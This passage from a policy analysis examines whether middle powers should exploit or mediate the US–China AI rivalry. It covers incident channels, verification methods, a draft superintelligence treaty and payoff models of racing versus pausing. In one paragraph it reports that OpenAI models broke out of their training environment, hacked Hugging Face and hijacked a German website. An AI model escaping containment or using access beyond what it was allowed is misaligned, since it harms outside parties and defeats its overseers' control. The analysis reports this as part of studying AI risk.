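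A draft letter from the US State Department comes closer to deliberate division. Brookings, citing a Reuters report of August 2026, says the draft is addressed to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI. According to the draft, membership in Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The immediate target seems to be China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, to which Kazakhstan also belongs.

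The draft letter does not mention China, however, so Washington could use the same wording against a joint project by Europe, Japan and South Korea. This would be the mildest method on Simmel's scale, preventing an alliance from forming. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter. Even so, a government considering such a project now has to consider how Washington might respond. Brookings suggests that Washington could threaten to attach new conditions to chip licenses or use security relationships to discourage members.

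Chinese open-weight models give third countries more freedom, because nobody can easily withdraw a model that a user has already downloaded. Countries also don't have to compete for copies. They are like Simmel's buying public, which benefits when producers compete for its business. Access to these models may be the most widespread gain from the rivalry, although some Chinese companies would probably release them without it. Users still need chips to run the models.

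Simmel's customers were strong only while the producers competed. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) warned that the United States and China may leave other countries little room once they have worked out their own strategies. Third countries would have fewer choices, even as the rivalry continued, if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models or if both governments insisted on exclusive ties.

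## What a third party could add to a US–China agreement on AI safety

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI safety without a mediator. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks. Former American officials believed these would also give Washington insight into China's advances and weak points, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. On September 20, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The two men kept American chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

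Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. But *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described quieter discussions at the same time. After the summit, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

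Their accounts of the results do not quite match.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange after September | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Outcome in Shenzhen | Some "joint guardrails" are needed, and humans must be involved in military decisions | AI should stay "always under human control" |

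The September texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise almost identical. For Shenzhen, *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) gives both Trump's remark about guardrails and the Chinese wording. The point about military AI comes from Bessent, as reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

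Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", but most researchers use the word for AI far more capable than people. A promise to limit superintelligence could therefore cover nearly all AI or no AI that exists yet. Trump said the two leaders discussed the subject in Shenzhen but did not go into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

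The military understanding is also loose. Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

The incident channel has similar gaps. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

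Neither September text gives a third country any role. Nixon and Mao needed others to carry their messages in 1970, but the two governments can now reach each other directly, so a third party would have to offer something else.

### A place to meet

A third country that hosts talks can make it easier for two rivals to keep meeting when relations are bad, since neither has to travel to the other's capital. Switzerland hosted the first official US–China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They produced no joint statement, and no second round followed before President Joe Biden left office. In 2025 American and Chinese trade negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur.

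China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This gives the dialogue a regular schedule, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it. A third country could offer a separate venue for the technical work. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis, and technical meetings are easier to hold regularly than summits.

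The two leaders themselves hardly need a third country to host them. All four of their meetings in 2026 are in the United States or China, where each can take credit in front of a home audience. Hosting also brings little influence, as Malaysia provided the rooms for talks but did not set American tariffs.

Hosts may have more effect when they convene researchers than when they convene governments. In April 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions, who drew up a shared list of priorities for AI safety research. They were probably able to agree because they had no power to commit their governments to anything.

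### Meetings of many countries

Since 2023 several countries have held larger summits that both powers attended. Britain invited China to the first, at Bletchley Park, and both powers signed its declaration. China signed the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States did not. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. None of these texts is binding, and the hosts shifted the focus from catastrophic risks at Bletchley to investment and development later.

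The United Nations has a more permanent forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. Any member state can take part, so countries without large AI models can at least raise their concerns with countries that have them.

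The Dialogue was never likely to produce a safety agreement between the two powers. Its mandate excludes military uses, and its formal result is a summary written by its chairs. The United States is also wary of UN involvement, and in February 2026 it and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. China has generally supported a large UN role, which may make American officials more suspicious of such a role.

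The other meetings that summer had narrower membership. The Group of Seven, which met in France in June, does not include China, and China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, launched in Shanghai in July, does not include the United States. Either group could develop rules among its own members, but neither is a neutral place for the two powers to negotiate. AI also came up at the UN General Assembly in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*), but the incident channel came from the bilateral talks.

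### Words both sides can accept

A mediator can also draft the agreement. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators wrote a draft agreement between Egypt and Israel, asked each side what was wrong with it, and revised it, producing 23 versions in all. Neither side had to accept a proposal from the other, and neither had to commit to a concession until it could see the whole agreement.

A third-party drafter could help with definitions. For example, they might replace "superintelligence" with a list of abilities, such as carrying out AI research without human help, and "serious incident" with a few specific events. The two powers could then argue about what belongs on each list instead of whose term to use.

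Smaller states have drafted AI texts before. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the UN resolution that created the Dialogue and the panel, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. But the resolution left out military AI and gave neither body any authority over governments. A third party can often write a text that both powers will accept by removing whatever they disagree about, as the eight neutral states did with inspections in 1962.

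Washington and Beijing might also prefer to draft the text themselves. Their officials produced nearly matching texts in September, and whoever writes the first draft has some influence over what people argue about. On military AI, they may even want the wording to stay vague, because a clear definition of a "major" operation would limit what each side's commanders may automate.

### Testing the models

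If the United States and China agree to keep certain dangerous models off the market, someone has to test what the models can do. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even if they share testing methods, each government would still have to trust the other's results.

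An independent laboratory could run the same tests on both sides' models. Britain's AI Security Institute has examined unreleased American models since 2024, and Singapore has helped run joint tests with similar institutes in other countries. China does not belong to these institutes' network, and it would probably see Britain as an American ally. Singapore may be more acceptable to both sides, though it would need more staff and computing power to test the largest models.

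China would learn more than the United States from an independent laboratory's tests of the other country's released models. American testers can already study Chinese open-weight models themselves, but the best American models are closed, so Chinese officials can test them only through the public service, with the developer's safeguards in place. Both countries would learn from tests of models that are still secret.

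Even friendly developers are cautious about letting others test their models. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. The two companies had completed a similar exercise in 2025, so the difficulty is unlikely to have been only technical. Governments have more to hide, because a test of a model's hacking ability may reveal software flaws that their intelligence services would like to use, and the laboratory that runs the test will also learn about those flaws.

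### Checking compliance

Nuclear negotiators have already tried to let an outsider verify a country's claims without seeing its secrets. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a method for confirming that sealed containers held plutonium from weapons. The detector's measurements would have revealed details of weapon design, so a second device, called an information barrier, gave inspectors only yes-or-no answers to a few questions, such as whether the container held more than a certain mass of plutonium.

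The owner had to be sure that the device leaked nothing else, and the inspectors had to be sure that the owner had not rigged it. Engineers made progress on both problems, but the three parties never used the method. Britain and Norway later built a similar device together, partly to learn whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such checks.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a comparable check for AI in 2023. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals while training it. The verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the computation on trusted chips and checks whether the results match the saved copies. If the developer had falsified 5 percent of the intervals, checking 60 of them would expose at least one about 95 percent of the time. The verifier needs the model and its training data for this, so each power might prefer to give them to a neutral institution rather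 than to its rival.

This method can only check training that a developer has declared. Someone also has to look for hidden data centers, and the United States and China have far better satellites and spies than any neutral country. But some third countries have useful records. South Korean companies know how much high-bandwidth memory they have sold and to whom. Each Nvidia H100 chip uses five stacks of it, so the sales records can be used to calculate the maximum number of H100s anyone could have built with Korean memory. China is developing its own supply, which will make these records less informative.

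Both powers could refuse outside inspectors on the grounds that inspection is a cover for espionage, as the Soviet Union argued during the test-ban talks. They may also doubt that a small country could resist pressure to overlook a violation or invent one.

### Keeping secrets

A government that uses the incident channel to report a serious accident with an AI model also reveals a weakness, and perhaps the model's existence. A third party might be well placed to solve this problem. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) mentions mistrust and accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to such a system.

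American pilots were similarly reluctant to report their own mistakes to the regulator that could punish them, so since 1976 the space agency NASA has collected the reports instead. It removes names and other identifying details before passing on the safety lessons. A neutral institution could do this for AI laboratories in both countries, telling everyone that a certain kind of safeguard had failed without saying where. This would work better for routine failures than for emergencies, when the other government needs to know immediately what has happened and who is responsible.

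A third party could also keep sealed records. Each power might deposit a list of its data centers, to be opened only after a formal accusation. Cryptography can partly replace the third party. A government can publish a short code calculated from its list, and if it later reveals the list, anyone can use the code to confirm that the list has not changed. But a government accused of cheating could refuse to reveal its list, whereas a third party with a copy could open it anyway.

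That power is also a reason not to appoint a trustee. The institution would be an obvious target for intelligence services, including those of the two countries it served. A leaked list of data centers could help an enemy plan an attack on them.

### Guaranteeing the terms

Even if two governments trust the inspectors, each may fear that the other will take what it wants and then stop complying. Algeria solved a short-term version of this problem in January 1981. Iran had held 52 Americans hostage for more than a year, the United States had frozen Iranian assets, and neither wanted to be the first to give up what it held.

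The United States moved nearly $8 billion of the assets into an account that Algeria's central bank controlled at the Bank of England. When Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, the bank released the money, much of it to repay Iran's lenders. The United States and Iran each made their promises to Algeria instead of signing an agreement with each other.

The exchange took about a day, and a bank could hold what Iran wanted. An AI safety agreement would have to last for years, and neither power can deposit its knowledge of how to build models. A third country also couldn't punish the United States or China if either broke its word. It can guarantee only what it controls, such as continued deliveries of memory chips or access to data centers on its territory. The countries best able to guarantee an agreement are therefore probably those with large AI industries, and these are also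 the least likely to be disinterested.

### An agreement built around the two powers

One detailed proposal gives almost all of these tasks to the two powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that believes superintelligence could kill everyone if companies build it with current methods. The researchers want nearly every country to join, but the United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement.

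| Task | Who would do it under the draft |
|---|---|
| Changing the terms | The two powers, by consensus; other members may only make recommendations |
| Testing models | A technical body whose head the two powers appoint |
| Approving medium-sized training runs | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree |
| Looking for violations | Mainly national intelligence services, with separate American and Chinese efforts |
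| Holding sensitive information | The technical body, which must pass everything it has to both powers |
| Responding to violations | The Council may call for sanctions, and any member may use force as a last resort |

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), slightly less than some leading models used in 2025, and requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. To enforce this, members would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored buildings. At full speed, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored group of this size could not break the ban quickly.

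More efficient training methods would weaken this limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, or to one twenty-seventh after three years. The draft therefore also restricts research into such methods. Inspectors would find compliance with that restriction much harder to verify than the location of chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors inside some organizations.

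Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for keeping the Council small. An agreement that left out either power would be useless, each power will insist on checking the other for itself, and a few members can change the rules faster than many when the technology changes. Their design also avoids the need for a neutral party that both powers trust, because neither has to trust anyone else's conclusions.

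But consensus between two members means that either can block almost anything. A surprise inspection of a suspected site, for example, requires the Council's unanimous approval, so the United States could veto an inspection of an American site. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council's members vote to stop it. Under the draft, a veto would at least be a warning sign, and the other power could respond with its own intelligence services, sanctions or force, which are much more dangerous than an inspection.

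Adding a neutral member to the Council would not help as long as every member has a veto. It would help if any two of the three members could order an inspection, but then each power would have to accept that its rival and the neutral member could overrule it. Alternatively, the powers could choose someone from a third country to head the technical body and let that person alone order a limited number of inspections, which would mean accepting an arbitrator for one narrow question.

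The draft also mentions that if the powers were worried about withdrawals, they could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. Suppose leaving would be worth 30 to a power with chips worth 40 abroad. It would stay only if it thought the chance of losing them was above 75 percent. The host would need to be willing to take a superpower's property, and both powers would need to believe this. The chips also lose value as better ones appear. Once they were worth less than 30, even certain seizure would not be enough to keep their owner in the agreement.

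Scher and colleagues do not include this option in their main text. They admit that the political will for the full agreement does not yet exist, and outline a gradual route from joint declarations to secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The September channel is a small step along this route. Neither government has publicly accepted a ban on larger models, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

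### Countries an agreement has to cover

Although a mediator can be replaced or left out, a third pole may be harder to leave out because its own AI program or its control of key inputs could defeat the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to reach the same point. A bilateral agreement could therefore begin without a third pole, but it might not last unless one joined.

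Some countries matter because of the chips they hold or make. The Emirati company G42 has a November 2025 license to import GB300s. Even if each counted as only one H100, together they would exceed the draft's limit for an unmonitored group of chips by a factor of more than two thousand. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as its own territory and would object to its signing as a state. Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections of its nuclear facilities although it is not a party to the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement.

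These countries would be negotiating over their own programs, so they would struggle to mediate neutrally on the same points. If the European Union proposed that the United States and China stop training larger models while European companies continued, both would suspect it of trying to catch up. They would find the proposal more believable if the EU accepted the same limit first.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits, shows how unequal terms can cause trouble. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The lower limits reflected the sizes of the fleets and kept the smaller navies from overtaking the larger ones. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. Third poles in AI may also accept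 a smaller share while they are behind and object to it once they could do better.

Under the November 2025 draft, most countries would have even less reason to be satisfied. They would give up control of their large chip clusters, without a vote on the Council, in exchange for protection from superintelligence and access to permitted AI services. Those that refused could face sanctions. The draft allows the Council to add members with special leverage over AI, which gives the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea something to bargain for. Smaller countries might see the agreement as a coalition of their two suppliers.

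### Coalitions that press both powers

Other proposals start with the smaller countries. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to act together and said that in AI they should avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). He was arguing mainly for independence. Proposals for middle powers to pool purchasing or combine technical strengths have a similar aim, and would not by themselves make the United States or China build AI more carefully.

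*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers first agree not to build superintelligence themselves and then use trade restrictions and other pressure to bring in more countries, eventually including the superpowers. Such a coalition would try to make having no agreement worse for the United States and China, so it would not be a mediator.

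A third party could also prepare for a later agreement. Its members could test verification methods on their own data centers, train inspectors and agree on definitions, so that these would be ready if an accident made the two powers want an agreement quickly. Seismologists did much the same for the nuclear test ban. The members would not need either superpower's approval for these preparations, although those that rely on American chips might need permission to install monitoring devices on them.

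Pressure is harder to organize. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could in theory withhold chipmaking machines, materials and memory until both powers accepted limits. But companies in those countries would lose their largest customers, each government would be tempted to let the others bear the losses, and both powers could retaliate with export controls of their own. A cutoff would also take more from the United States, because China already cannot buy the most advanced machines. The United States could then accuse the coalition of helping China.

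Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania had no such leverage when they called on the nuclear powers to halt testing in the 1980s. In 1986 they offered to help monitor a halt. The Soviet Union, which had already paused its tests, welcomed the offer. The Reagan administration declined because it still wanted to test.

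## Whether a third AI pole does better to exploit or to mediate

A third pole could use its influence with the United States and China to get better terms for itself, or to make the two more likely to agree on limits to dangerous AI. It can do some of each, but a government that has just threatened one of them with selling its chipmaking machines to the other is poorly placed to mediate. The case for either course rests on premises, some of which may be true while others are false.

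### The case for exploiting

1. The rivalry raises the price that one or both powers will pay for the third party's favor.
2. The third party can collect that price.
3. The third party's share of the danger from an AI race is small, or its own choice does not affect the danger.

An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, argues that democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should help the United States in return for lasting access to the best American models. It predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence and leave these countries far behind. But it also argues that the United States can't be sure of beating China and needs its allies' chips, machines and diplomatic support. If the United States refuses the deal, the essay says, the allies should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China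 instead, though it admits this is far outside what governments would now consider.

Whether the rivalry gets a third country better terms depends on how the two powers treat AI. AI Frontiers distinguishes a world in which both mainly want to sell it from one in which they guard it as a weapon. In the first, a country can balance between them and take the better offer. In the second, they share their best systems only with trusted partners, so other countries have to pick a patron and prove that they can keep its secrets. The United States could also restrict its technology while China spreads its own cheaply. This is closest to the situation in 2026, and AI Frontiers considers it the hardest for third countries, because one that settles for cheap Chinese systems may later find that it needed the American ones.

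The threat to change sides must also be believable. Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, so carrying out the threat could harm them more than losing access to a model would.

The allies may find it harder to secure the promised access than to negotiate it. The United States might withdraw access once superintelligence had made it strong enough to manage without allies. Forethought suggests "kill switches" that would let the allies destroy American data centers in response. It also suggests designing superintelligence to refuse any order to attack the allies or interfere with their sovereignty. But it concedes that a fully binding version would require the United States to hand military and political power to AI permanently, and that outsiders could hardly verify that it had no loopholes.

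*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls relying on a patron the "Vassal's Wager". The paper points out that the patron must win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a devastating war, and even then the ally can only hope that the patron will respect its independence. If the chances of these four things, each given the ones before it, were 60, 85, 90 and 70 percent, the wager would have about a 32 percent chance of success. A country that expects to lose its independence anyway might still accept these odds.

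The third premise is the weakest for a third pole. A nuclear war or an uncontrolled superintelligence would also harm countries that had stayed out of the race. A small country might reasonably think its choices don't affect these dangers, but a third pole is by definition a country whose choices both powers must take into account. If Washington pays a high price for memory chips because they speed up American AI, selling them probably speeds up the race. The first and third premises can both hold only if a power is paying for something that doesn't speed up the race, such as a diplomatic statement or a promise not to buy from the other power.

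### The case for mediating

1. Racing raises a risk that the third party shares.
2. The third party's effort makes an agreement more likely.
3. The two powers reward the third party, or at least do not punish it.

Two papers from 2026 set out the first premise in detail. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues) examines when it would be in a state's own interest to pause work on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −C. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while a winner that paused has none. "Pausing" therefore means going ahead slowly and safely, and one of the two states still wins.

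Racing improves a state's chance of winning, and how much depends on how uncertain the technology is. Suppose two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything (W = 1). At the lower of the two uncertainty levels that Roussel and colleagues plot, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. If losing control is three times as bad as winning is good (C = 3), each state's average payoffs are as follows.

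| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| State races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does better to match what it expects the other to do, whether that is pausing or racing. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of "Trust". By their formulas, it holds in this example when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below that range both states race whatever they expect, and above it both pause. A fourth outcome is possible when one state is well ahead. If the leader would win an equal contest 88 percent of the time and C is 2, the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it.

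A mediator would be most useful in the Trust range, because both sides want the same outcome and need only believe each other. Vouching for each side to the other, as in Kydd's theory, could be enough. If C is only 1, reassurance is useless, since each state would race even if certain that the other would pause. A third party would then have to change the stakes, for example by guaranteeing the loser access to important technology. If this reduced the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, the lower limit of the Trust range would fall to about 0.8, and a mutual pause would become possible.

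The 15 percent is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These surveys measure opinion and do not compare racing with pausing. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. But in September 2026 President Trump rejected calls to slow down and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026).

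Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) offer no such model in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a country that races risks being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of its AI. War becomes more likely because automated weapons leave less time for decisions and because AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides may expect to win. A state might also attack to stop its rival from gaining a decisive lead, though they doubt that leaders would go to war with a nuclear power over something that still sounds like science fiction. Racing makes losing control more likely because it takes time and money from safety research and favors whoever is least cautious.

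A third country has little stake in which rival wins unless it has tied itself to one of them, but it shares the other two risks. Some harm has already crossed borders. The German Marshall Fund describes how OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July 2026 and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and it links to a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website. Neither incident was close to a catastrophe, and neither shows that rivalry with China was the cause.

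Rendall and colleagues also doubt that there is a race yet. China does not obviously talk or act as though it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. They fear that American talk of a race could provoke a real one. If they are right, a third country that bargains by telling each government how generous the other's offers are could, by that alone, make a race more likely.

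The second premise, that the third party's effort makes an agreement more likely, has the least evidence. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that middle powers have to build international safety frameworks because the superpowers have put their own interests first. But the need for a mediator doesn't show that one would succeed. Tran suggests more specifically that capable third countries can mediate and certify where the two powers cannot verify each other's claims.

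Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks outside attempts to influence American and Chinese AI development are failing. The European Union has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and Leicht expects companies to ask the US government for help whenever a rule becomes too burdensome. He also does not expect Washington to let other countries tell it what to do about AI. Most of these examples involve pressure, though, and a government that resents foreign rules may still accept a foreign venue or a test it has asked for.

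Even so, Europe's recent experience is discouraging. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed slowing AI development on September 16, 2026, and eight EU countries supported a call at the United Nations to control the most advanced models. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, observes that neither step affected the summit later that month. China also has a reason to refuse a joint slowdown, which would freeze the American lead just as China's advantage in electricity supply starts to matter more.

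As for the third premise, neither power seems to have punished Europe for these statements, perhaps because the statements harmed neither of them. Leicht expects retaliation against countries that interfere with American companies. A country that only carries messages or hosts meetings runs less risk, but it can't expect much reward either. In the Peacemaker Game, third parties seldom intervened when they could only lose by it.

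### Comparing the two

A simple model shows how these premises combine. Let a₀ be the chance of an effective agreement if the third party exploits the rivalry, and a₁ the chance if it mediates. The chance of a catastrophe is p_R if the rivalry continues and p_A under an agreement, and a catastrophe would cost the third party L. Exploiting earns a rent of r as long as there is no agreement. Mediating earns a reward of m if the talks succeed, and the third party keeps a rent of k if they fail. Mediating pays if

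(a₁ − a₀)(p_R − p_A)L + a₁m + (1 − a₁)k > (1 − a₀)r

The first term is the expected loss that mediation prevents. The next two are what the mediator can expect to earn, and the right-hand side is the rent it could expect from exploiting.

Suppose two rivals have a 10 percent chance of reaching an agreement without mediation, and an agreement would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points. A third party that exploits the rivalry earns a rent of 1 if the rivals don't agree, or 0.9 on average. A mediator earns 0.2 if the talks succeed and nothing if they fail. The third party would lose 500 in a catastrophe, so each percentage point that mediation adds to the chance of agreement prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.05 × 500 = 0.25. To do better than exploiting, mediation therefore has to raise the chance of agreement by about 3.5 points, to 13.5 percent. If the mediator can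 keep half its rent when talks fail, 1.7 points are enough.

All these values are invented, and the answer is very sensitive to how much safer an agreement would make the world.

| How much an agreement lowers the chance of catastrophe | Points mediation must add if it keeps no rent | Points it must add if it keeps half |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 points | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 point | 16.9 | 9.1 |
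| 0.5 points | 32.6 | 19.5 |
| 0.1 points | Never pays | Never pays |

The first row uses Roussel and colleagues' assumption that racing carries a 15 percent risk and pausing carries none. Sceptics would choose a lower row. Rendall and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the idea that AI will improve itself explosively, and others who expect production and procurement to slow AI's effects. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. This would reduce the danger of a disarming attack, but not of losing control. Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something no one can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

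A sceptic, or a government that looks only as far as the next election, could also accept the probabilities and lower L, the loss. Counting only a fifth of the loss has the same effect as assuming that an agreement lowers the danger by 1 point instead of 5. With the original values, retaliation worth 2 would raise the required improvement from 3.5 to 11.4 points.

Nobody can measure how much a mediator adds, even afterward. Macmillan worked for a test ban for more than four years, yet historians credit the treaty mainly to other causes. A government could probably estimate its rent from exploiting the rivalry to within a factor of two or three, but it would have to guess whether its mediation added one percentage point or ten.

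The model also leaves out several things that could change the choice.

- Exploiting may itself make an agreement less likely. If it lowers the chance from 10 to 8 percent, mediation pays once it raises the chance to 11.6 percent, which is only 1.6 points more than if the third party had done nothing.
- A third party can reduce the danger without an agreement. Rendall and colleagues note that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so safety methods are worth giving away. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.
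- An agreement may be bad. If it is easy to cheat on, it could make both powers less careful, and p_A could be higher than p_R.
- The third party could build its own leading AI instead. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, argues that a country that wants real independence has no other way to get it, but admits that middle powers have never come close. Brookings thinks that no coalition of them could match American spending. Success might also increase the danger, since Roussel and colleagues expect pausing to be rational less often when there are more competitors.

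### When there are several third parties

The European Union, Japan, South Korea and the UAE would all benefit from a safer agreement, whichever of them brought it about. Each would rather keep profiting from the rivalry and let another mediate.

Suppose one mediator would raise the chance of agreement from 10 to 14 percent and a second would add nothing. With the original values, a third party on its own would mediate, because it would get 1.03 from mediating, counting the reduced danger as a gain, and 0.9 from exploiting. But if another country mediates, the third party can get 1.86 by continuing to exploit. If two such countries decide separately and neither knows what the other will do, the stable result is that each mediates with a probability of 13 percent, and the chance that at least one does so is 25 percent. Mediation becomes less likely as the number of possible mediators grows,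 and with five countries the chance falls to 16 percent.

They could avoid this by agreeing on who will mediate. If the other four each gave the mediator about 0.17, each of the five would get 1.69, nearly twice what they get if nobody mediates. Instead of money, the others could lend experts, share the cost of a testing laboratory or promise to buy from the mediator if one of the powers retaliates.

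Promises like these may not last. Leicht objects to coalitions that would pressure the superpowers because they offer "great rewards for defection". The first member to leave could get a favorable deal from Washington or Beijing, which would want to encourage others to follow. The defector would also still benefit if the remaining members succeeded.

One remedy is to make commitments conditional. The 2025 proposal for a middle-power coalition against superintelligence would take effect only once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population, so no country would have to face the superpowers alone. The European Union, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada easily meet the economic condition but have only about 9 percent of the world's people, so they would need India or many smaller countries. Adding them would give the coalition more weight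 but its members more reasons to disagree.

Mediating requires fewer partners than applying pressure. One country can host a meeting or test a model, but a cutoff of chipmaking supplies fails if an important supplier keeps selling. Free riding is therefore a bigger obstacle to pressure than to mediation, although it affects both.

### Doing both in turn

A third party could exploit the rivalry first and use what it gains to mediate later. Forethought's plan resembles this, in that middle powers would first build their economic and military strength, then demand a pause if they saw the United States heading for total dominance. Leicht also thinks middle powers might influence AI development again one day, but only once they have grown strong by pursuing their own interests.

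Forethought warns, however, that middle powers will have less leverage the longer they wait, because the United States will be further ahead. Suppose mediation would add 6 points to the chance of agreement today but only 4 points next year. With the original values, the third party loses 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 by waiting, so a year of exploiting must gain it more than that. Meanwhile, the race continues, perhaps faster because of what the third party has sold.

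A country can also lose leverage through an ordinary business decision. Chatham House considers Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind, for more than $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain. At the time, many people saw the purchase as a vote of confidence in British AI.

A country that exploits the rivalry first may also lose its reputation as a possible mediator. A government that has taken sides in return for chips can still give its partner unwelcome advice, as Macmillan did with Eisenhower, but the other power has little reason to believe what that government says. A government that has taken payment from both sides has shown them that its support can be bought.

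A third pole that mediates first may, if it succeeds, have less rivalry left to exploit. But an agreement on AI safety would not end competition over markets, and a country could still choose between American and Chinese suppliers. In the model, some of the rent would remain after an agreement.

A third country may find it easier to exploit the rivalry on some subjects and mediate on others. It could let both powers compete to sell it ordinary AI services while it helps them compare safety tests. This works best if the country does not profit from the things that make the race dangerous. Buying cheap Chinese models for offices and hospitals would probably not undermine its position as a mediator, but promising to supply one side's largest training clusters might.

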